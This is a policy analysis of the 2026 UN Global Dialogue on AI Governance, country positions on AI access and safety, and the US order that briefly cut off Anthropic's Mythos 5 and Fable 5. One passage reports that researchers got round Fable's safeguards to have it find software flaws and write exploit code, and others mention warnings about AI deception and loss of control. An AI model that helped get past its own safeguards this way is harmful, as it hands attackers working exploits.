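More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! analysis by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. By either count, more than four-fifths of the UN's members were there.

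The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. Ministers gave short statements in the plenary, and separate sessions dealt with AI's opportunities and effects, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. There was too little time for every government to speak, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records the chair apologising on the second afternoon to those that had not been able to.

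In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had suggested aiming for a global roadmap. The Dialogue instead produced a summary by its co-chairs, which no government had to sign. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
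- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs probably chose these four points because few governments would dispute them. The co-chairs did not say who should pay for the investment, and none of the points is specifically about the most capable models.

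The UN also introduced an improved online guide to its own AI work, which lists more than 1,000 projects and should help a ministry find a course or an adviser. Figures announced at the launch show that this help is scattered, since only 87 projects involved more than one UN body. Tools and research papers were far more common than training.

### What governments asked for

| Speaker | On access | On safety |
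|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Lasting capacity-building, finance and technology transfer | Transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, with help to put them into practice |
| European Union | "Widely accessible" AI, and an offer to share its experience of regulation | Rules based on risk, independent science and timely information about frontier AI |
| United States | Spreading complete American AI systems to partner countries | Voluntary cooperation between governments and industry |
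| Indonesia | Computing power, AI in local languages and voluntary finance | Privacy and human oversight, but "capacity before compliance" |
| Pakistan | Shared computing, open-source models and progress on the UN fund | Human oversight, with legal responsibility resting on people |
| Malawi | Energy, computing power and digital skills | Transparency and fairness, with a warning about the cost of high standards |

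#### The developing countries' bloc

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The group wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated courses and strengthen universities, regulators and research centres. It also wanted governments to put Guterres's voluntary financing options into practice.

In its short paragraph on safety, the bloc accepted transparency, human oversight and respect for international law as essential, but said these principles needed "concrete support" so that all countries could apply them. This resembles the bargain researchers had proposed, though the bloc did not offer to accept any particular safety rule in return for help.

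The Group of 77 said the panel's report confirmed its concerns about concentrated computing power and unequal capacity, but did not mention the panel's warnings about deception or loss of control. The omission weakens the group's case, because those warnings are a good reason to pay for more testers in developing countries.

A smaller coalition, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, also made a statement. China and Zambia launched it, and it first met in December 2024, according to CGTN (2025). At one of its events in 2025, China's ambassador Fu Cong defended developing countries' right to develop and use AI on an equal footing and said the UN should play a central role, China Daily reported. The group gives China a forum in which to lead on training and cooperation, whereas the United States makes its offer to individual partners.

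#### Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) focuses more on the dangers of AI. Roberto Viola, who spoke for the EU, warned of a race to the bottom and said criminals could use AI to look for weaknesses in power grids. He also insisted that the science panel be free of outside pressure. He described Europe's plans to expand its computing capacity but did not offer any of it to developing countries.

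The EU and the Group of 77 proposed different measures of success. The EU wanted a clearer view of AI's opportunities and challenges, and a willingness to keep working together. The Group of 77 wanted more developing countries to obtain knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology. A good discussion in Geneva could meet the EU's measure, but meeting the Group of 77's would require someone to provide those resources.

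The American representative, Katie Strickland, called voluntary cooperation with industry the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. In the part of her speech that the transcript records, she did not repeat Washington's rejection of UN governance. She hoped to work with partner countries to spread the "full AI stack", from chips to applications. A country could get excellent technology this way, but it would negotiate alone with a much stronger supplier.

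Britain was more specific than most rich countries about the help it was already giving. Its minister mentioned support for 13 AI laboratories and for tools in more than 40 African languages.

#### Indonesia, Pakistan and Malawi

Under the slogan "capacity before compliance", Indonesia objected to a single set of rules for countries with very different means. It was willing to regulate where it could, and its own policy suggests the slogan was not a request to postpone safety. Minister Meutya Hafid described rules that keep children under 16 off high-risk digital platforms, and said platforms had reportedly closed five million accounts in five months.

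Pakistan's minister said inclusion without investment was "an empty promise". She wanted poorer countries to help write technical standards as well as receive computing power.

Malawi's minister said his country lacks reliable energy, affordable data and trained people, yet others expect it to meet the same standards as richer countries. He said it therefore had to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". Cheaper access alone would not solve this, because a hospital in Lilongwe would still need someone to check any AI system it bought, and lower standards would leave its patients bearing the risk.

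### Agreement on access, division over human rights

Ayalew and colleagues found that access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that might lead to real commitments. It fits the UN's work on development, and governments can support it without agreeing on a common law for AI. AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows that companies also accepted that access alone is not enough.

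There was less agreement about finance. *Governing AI Together*, the Global Network Initiative's summary of a side meeting, calls finance the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide. Companies asked for policies that would support investment, developing countries wanted a fund, and the United States preferred deals with partners.

Participants disagreed more openly about human rights. Ayalew and colleagues found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77, the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on international human rights law.

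This was not simply a dispute between rich and poor countries. Japan is rich, and Uruguay had read out the Group of 77's statement. India and Indonesia also defended human rights in their speeches. A bloc as large as the Group of 77 has to leave out language that some members would resist, so its silence on human rights does not mean that all its members oppose including them. Its call for safeguards against discrimination also partly overlaps with human rights protections.

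The wording still matters for access. A government can use AI to improve its clinics or to watch its citizens, and the panel warns that AI has made surveillance of whole populations easier. A fund that measured only how much computing power a country received could pay for both uses. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions asked for bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. Donors could at least refuse to finance those uses.

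### The UN route and the summits

The UN's clearest advantage is universal membership, which let Malawi speak in Geneva without waiting for a host to invite it. The Dialogue also has a mandate that does not change with each host, and ITU and UNESCO jointly run its secretariat. Countries can bring a request for finance back to the same forum the next year.

The Dialogue was open, but attending it could be hard. The Group of 77 had asked for travel support in April, and African representatives in Geneva complained that high visa refusal rates kept experts away, according to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026). This problem may continue in New York, where the Dialogue meets next in May 2027.

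The summits have been faster to convene than the UN Dialogue. The Bletchley meeting took place five months after Rishi Sunak announced it, but the Dialogue first met almost two years after world leaders agreed to start it. Paris and New Delhi hosted summits in the meantime. The slower UN process won wider consent, but two years is a long time in a field where test results can become outdated within months.

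The summits have also secured more commitments from companies than the Dialogue did. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Geneva that governance had fallen behind the technology, but the co-chairs' conclusions contain nothing comparable to the pledges companies made in Seoul. A prime minister who invites a few company heads can press them to sign a document before they arrive. This is harder at a meeting with more than 1,000 organisations and no agreed text.

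The summits' third advantage, focus, has weakened. Bletchley and Seoul concentrated on the most capable models, but the New Delhi declaration did not contain the word "risk". The UN panel was much franker about loss of control, and several leaders in Geneva warned of AI that improves itself.

Detailed work on extreme risks, however, took place alongside the main programme. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global dialogue on AI governance* describes an expert meeting on a possible global compact, where researchers compared the policies of the United States, China, the EU and five other countries. They found some common ground on testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting incidents. They also discussed the influence of countries that buy AI, a group that could include most of the countries asking for access.

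Ayalew and colleagues found little in the official statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security. The summits could take on that work with the leading developers, but countries that do not take part would need a way to question the results. The five civil-society coalitions asked for stronger links between the two processes. One inexpensive link would be for each summit host to report to the Dialogue on what companies had promised and delivered, and to take questions raised there back to the companies.

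## June to December 2026: limits on the strongest models and competing plans for the next meetings

A little over three weeks before the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, the United States cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable AI models under an order that lasted 18 days. By the end of the year, the United States had also tightened its controls on AI chips and China had drafted its own export controls, while both were offering AI to developing countries. Governments are now preparing for the next meetings with competing plans, some for more oversight of AI and others for less.

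### The order of 12 June

Both models came from Anthropic. Its Mythos models find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so in April Anthropic released the first one only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June it released a new version, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, on general sale.

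Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world without a licence. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

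Lutnick relied on laws that control exports of civilian technology that a hostile country's military intelligence could use. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the step unprecedented, because the department had not previously treated a customer's access to a model as an export. Earlier American controls applied mainly to chips, which a data centre can keep running after the rules change, whereas a hospital that uses a model on a company's servers can lose access the same evening.

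#### Why the government acted

Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

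Anthropic denied that this was dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order kept a bank in Accra from using Fable but did little to stop an attacker. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, though it also says that researchers from the US government's testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

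Anthropic accepted on the day of the order that a government needs some way to stop a dangerous release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it asked for a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The June order had no published threshold or notice period. It came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

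#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

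Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often, so a programmer in Lagos trying to fix a bug will sometimes get an answer from an older model. This added safety inconveniences ordinary users, but much less than losing the model would.

The June restriction had ended, but access to Mythos 5 remained unequal. At the start of July, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend access to foreign partners. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners approved by the administration. As with the June restriction, American officials had a say in who used a new model first, though this time no licence was involved.

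### How developing countries reacted

Dewald van Staden, co-founder of the South African start-up Siglia, spent the Friday of the order moving software agents onto Fable 5. By Sunday his "staff" of 275 agents had stopped working, he told TechCentral for its article *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*. He compared the order with the Covid-19 pandemic, when rich countries hoarded vaccines. The comparison goes too far, since Americans lost Fable too and older Claude models still worked. But van Staden lost a service he was paying for, without warning, and had nobody in his own country to appeal to.

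Few institutions were in his position, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, as Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* points out. The paper argues that the lasting effect was to show governments how easily it could happen again. African governments had no part in the dispute behind the order and learned of it from the news.

#### India

India had more at stake than most developing countries. According to Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*, it is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude models, with 5.8% of use on the company's website, and had recently gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that a senior Indian official said the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The government was already planning a much larger budget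 for the second phase of its national AI programme, partly so that India would not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

Indian security companies worried more about losing Mythos than about losing Fable. Pankit Desai, who runs one of them, said losing Fable would hardly matter but losing Mythos was a setback. The head of another said Indian banks would have to return to older tools and manual checks, and would need weeks instead of hours to fix flaws. Both men sell security services, so they may have exaggerated the danger, but the order clearly withheld a defensive tool as well as an offensive one.

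Indian commentators also recalled the years after the country's 1974 nuclear test, when suppliers refused to sell it sensitive technology and India developed more of its own. Unlike Malawi, India has the engineers and subsidised chips to make a start, so it may be able to do the same with AI.

#### Africa

Before June, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had already published draft AI policies that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica's *Africa's Four Biggest Tech Economies Admit Heavy Dependence on US Big Tech*. A South African draft reached the same conclusion, but the government withdrew it in April because the AI tools used to help write it had invented citations.

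Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, and adding more has been difficult. The $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya has stalled because the government would not commit to buying as much computing as the companies demanded. The government's caution is understandable, since it has many other things to pay for, but it leaves Kenya relying on computers in other countries.

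The Atlantic Council considers four responses:

- African governments could require AI companies to run their models on local servers. This would not have helped in June, because American export law generally follows the company and its technology wherever the server stands.
- They could buy from China, which replaces one foreign dependence with another.
- They could build shared African computing and research centres, which might take five to ten years.
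- They could negotiate together, through the African Union or regional bodies, for a say in how access is restored after a cutoff.

The Atlantic Council favours joint negotiation as the only option that could work quickly. It cites the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and American companies sold weaker versions abroad. The European Union negotiated as a bloc and won relief for its members first, and African countries benefited only later. The precedent is encouraging for blocs but less so for Africa, which has much less to offer American companies than Europe did.

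A single ministry could take a cheaper precaution now by keeping an open-weight model ready in case a hosted service fails. Tanzania is doing something similar on a larger scale. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads its information technology commission, is developing a national model that local start-ups can build on using either Chinese or American AI.

#### Washington's answer

At the G7 summit in France, days after the order, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*. France had invited Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya to the summit's discussions, but it is unclear whether any of them would qualify. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme will increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those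 without. It also notes that a ban on foreign users, though meant to improve safety, shuts out foreign safety institutes and so weakens the shared evidence needed to handle a crisis.

In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to reject talk of a "kill switch", according to The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. He said the government had no "magic button". This was narrowly true, because Lutnick had used a letter, but foreign customers still lost access to two models within hours. Rubio also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as local content rules and requirements to keep data in the country, and to describe building rival AI from scratch as wasteful. In New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios had presented American technology as a route to sovereignty.

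### New limits on chips

On 19 November the United States extended its chip controls. American companies, and foreign ones reselling American technology, now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). All but Singapore are developing countries. The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would pass the chips on to China.

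The rule allows sales with a licence, but it treats local and American buyers differently. It exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in São Paulo while a Brazilian competitor waits for a licence. Brazilians could rent computing power from the American company, but their government wants to reduce that dependence.

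The second part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, says it wants to stop them from using foreign data centres to avoid the restrictions on shipping chips to China. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide them with more computing power than about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips supply. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get one, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). A Malaysian data centre that loses large Chinese customers could lose the income that pays for computers used by local firms.

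The Commerce Department may add more countries to the list. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that governments and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and that the rule formally cancels the Biden administration's plan to sort buyers into tiers. The new approach is less sweeping, since most developing countries are not on the list, but a government planning a data centre cannot be sure that its country will stay off it.

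By contrast, in July the United States improved the export-control status of the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 AI summit, and set up a way for approved organisations there to obtain advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Washington cited the country's status as a defence partner and its promises to protect sensitive technology. This arrangement exchanges access for safeguards, as some researchers want for AI in general. But the safeguards are meant to keep chips from unauthorised users and do not cover how safely anyone uses them. Few developing countries also have as much money or military value to offer.

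### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on AI exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

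The exemptions matter most to developing countries. The draft does not apply to people who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of use that Lutnick's letter stopped. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and it promises a simpler licence for open-source exports. A health ministry could therefore keep running a Chinese open-weight model it had already downloaded and keep using Chinese chatbots online.

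If a future model used a listed technology, its developer might need approval before publishing the weights, even under the simpler procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials could use the procedure for safety, by holding back models that help people make weapons, or to reward friendly countries. A buyer would have trouble telling from outside which purpose officials had.

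### What China offers

China's main new institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. At the conference, China also announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing. China's planning ministry published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open technology and "security governance".

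President Xi Jinping presented China as a partner of developing countries in his speech there. According to *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), he called for more open-source AI and promised to help align rules and technical standards through the new organisation. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which could easily be read as a reference to the June order. China's own draft export controls followed three months later.

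The organisation has not yet delivered much. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and some saw it as being for show, without clear commitments. They thought China's diplomacy had done less to build capacity abroad than its open models, which a university in Dakar can download whether or not its government has joined the organisation.

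#### Free models and their conditions

Capelouto compares China's strategy with its exports of cheap solar panels and electric cars, which helped Chinese companies set standards and take over markets. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, held straight after the Global Dialogue, Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere how open models could help their economies. Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business, said AI could be a resource like energy and that the rest of the world needed a choice.

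Countries that use these models face no publicly announced safety conditions, such as accepting inspections, running tests or reporting incidents. This makes the models attractive to governments that distrust foreign supervision, but ministries must find out for themselves whether a model gives, for example, dangerous medical advice in Hausa. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the promised safety framework.

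China is paying some attention to safety. A government research academy used the Geneva summit to invite organisations around the world to share benchmarks and testing capacity. That could help countries with few testers, provided they can examine Chinese models as critically as American ones.

Many officials in developing countries remain wary of Chinese models. Some Chinese developers do not disclose their training data, and their models can repeat Beijing's positions on sensitive subjects. Capelouto gives the example of an economic agency that uses a DeepSeek-based assistant to study the chip industry and gets answers that reflect China's views on Taiwan. Such bias matters less to a clinic than to a foreign ministry, and users can change an open-weight model's behaviour. Cameroon is nevertheless testing a small model for civil servants that runs on an IBM computer.

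The supply of free models may also shrink. The experts in the Tanner discussion saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases and a mix of open and closed models, because they too need to make money.

### What the United States offers

The American programme to export complete AI systems has been part of the Trump administration's national AI strategy since 2025, and in New Delhi the administration promised to help pay for the systems. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the June order showed decision makers no longer considered the strategy behind the programme relevant.

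Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, expects the distrust to last. He was acting Commerce Secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American agencies collected data from internet companies, and watched foreign customers look for alternatives. The government later changed its rules and published more about its surveillance, but Europe's highest court still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. According to Kerry, 46 countries are now spending public money on about 135 projects to develop their own AI.

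The comparison is imperfect because the surveillance went on for years, while the restriction on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. But customers who disliked the surveillance could still use the service. Kerry proposes a law setting out how the government reviews advanced models, so foreign customers would at least know what to expect.

The main diplomatic instrument is Pax Silica, the coalition on chips and minerals that India joined in February. Ten more partners, including Argentina, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at a summit in Washington in June, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. The experts told Tanner and colleagues that many participants wanted assurances of continued access to American models.

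The coalition's first funding will do little for countries that lack computing power. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals. The first project will be a trial with Panama's ports and customs.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What is on offer | Open-weight models, low prices and training | Complete systems, from chips to applications, with help to pay for them |
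| Who has joined | 29 countries in the new organisation | 24 partners in Pax Silica |
| Safety conditions | None announced for users of open models | Controls on who may obtain chips and some models |
| What can be withdrawn | Online services and future models | Online services, chips not yet delivered and updates |

Neither offer requires a country to show that it uses AI safely. The American conditions are about rivals and resale, and Rubio's instructions to diplomats show that the US government wants buyers to have fewer rules of their own on content and data. A developing country may still do well to combine parts of both offers, such as American chips and a Chinese open-weight model adapted by local engineers, but it would then have to do most of the safety testing itself.

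### Plans for the next meetings

| Plan | Who decides | Safety | Help for countries without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles, before G20 leaders in December 2026 | G20 governments, under American leadership | Light regulation and no new AI regulators | No fund or shared computing; fewer rules for suppliers |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21 and 22 June 2027 | Switzerland and the governments it invites | Still open | Still open |
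| Manchester Compact, for the G20 in November 2027 | G20 governments, under British leadership | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Public benefit as a general aim |

#### The Carolina Principles

G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles in September, under the American presidency, and leaders are due to consider them in Florida in December. The principles favour light regulation and oppose new regulators for AI. The G20 includes several large developing countries, such as Brazil, India and Indonesia, but most of the countries with the least access to AI are not members. The United States also excluded South Africa, the only African country in the group, from this year's meetings.

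There is a reasonable case for the advice against new regulators. A country with three AI specialists might do better to place them in the health ministry and the central bank than in a new agency that competes with both. Avoiding a new agency also saves some money, but the existing bodies would still need funding and training to examine AI products, for example to judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe.

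The principles are also hard to reconcile with the American government's own conduct. In June it stopped the sale of a model over a safety concern, and it has asked developers to give officials early access to new models. Developing countries that followed the principles would rely even more on these American checks, which exist mainly to protect American security.

#### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach a very different kind of agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent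 checks and beneficial use.

This would bring loss of control to a leaders' meeting for the first time since Seoul. Incident reports would also be useful to developing countries, because a hospital in Lilongwe, for example, could learn before buying a product that it had failed elsewhere. Independent checks would help most if countries without testers could see the results and ask for tests in their own languages.

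Britain has so far given much less detail about access. Beneficial use is a worthy aim, but it commits no one to providing computing power, training or money. A commitment to provide one of these would give poorer members a stronger reason to support the compact and make it easier to defend to the countries outside the G20 that it would affect.

Its biggest obstacle is the United States, which rejected international governance of AI in New Delhi. Burnham would need the US government, which is behind the Carolina Principles, to accept nearly the opposite advice within a year. He has also weakened his position at home by indicating that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Rishi Sunak had the same difficulty before Bletchley. A British law on incident reports would give other governments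 a model to copy.

#### Geneva and New York

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland will choose the guests and has the most freedom to connect safety with access. It co-chaired the New Delhi working group on inclusion with Nigeria, and Swiss researchers built the open model Apertus. It also has less at stake than the United States or China in which country's AI wins, but it cannot offer chips or models on the scale that either of them can.

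The companies that signed the New Delhi commitments are due to provide their data on how people use AI by this summit. Switzerland could ask each company to present its figures in public, along with its test results in languages other than English. No earlier host has asked companies to report publicly on their pledges in this way.

The UN's Global Dialogue, the only one of these meetings open to every country, will meet a month earlier, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the Tanner discussion pointed out that its current mandate covers only this one further session, while the scientific panel's runs for three years. Governments will have to extend the Dialogue's mandate if they want it to continue. They can use the New York session to agree on what they want from Geneva, such as notice before a supplier cuts off a model or a right to see test results.

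Company heads are taking part in this diplomacy more regularly. In July the ITU, Rwandan President Paul Kagame and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, launched a commission of about 44 members. It includes executives from NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and leaders from countries including Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Its priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The commission gives those countries direct contact with suppliers they would otherwise struggle to meet, though it also brings the suppliers customers.

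The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. It has money, data centres and two of the developers that signed the Seoul commitments. It belongs to BRICS and depends on American chips, so it has reason to keep both China and the United States involved.
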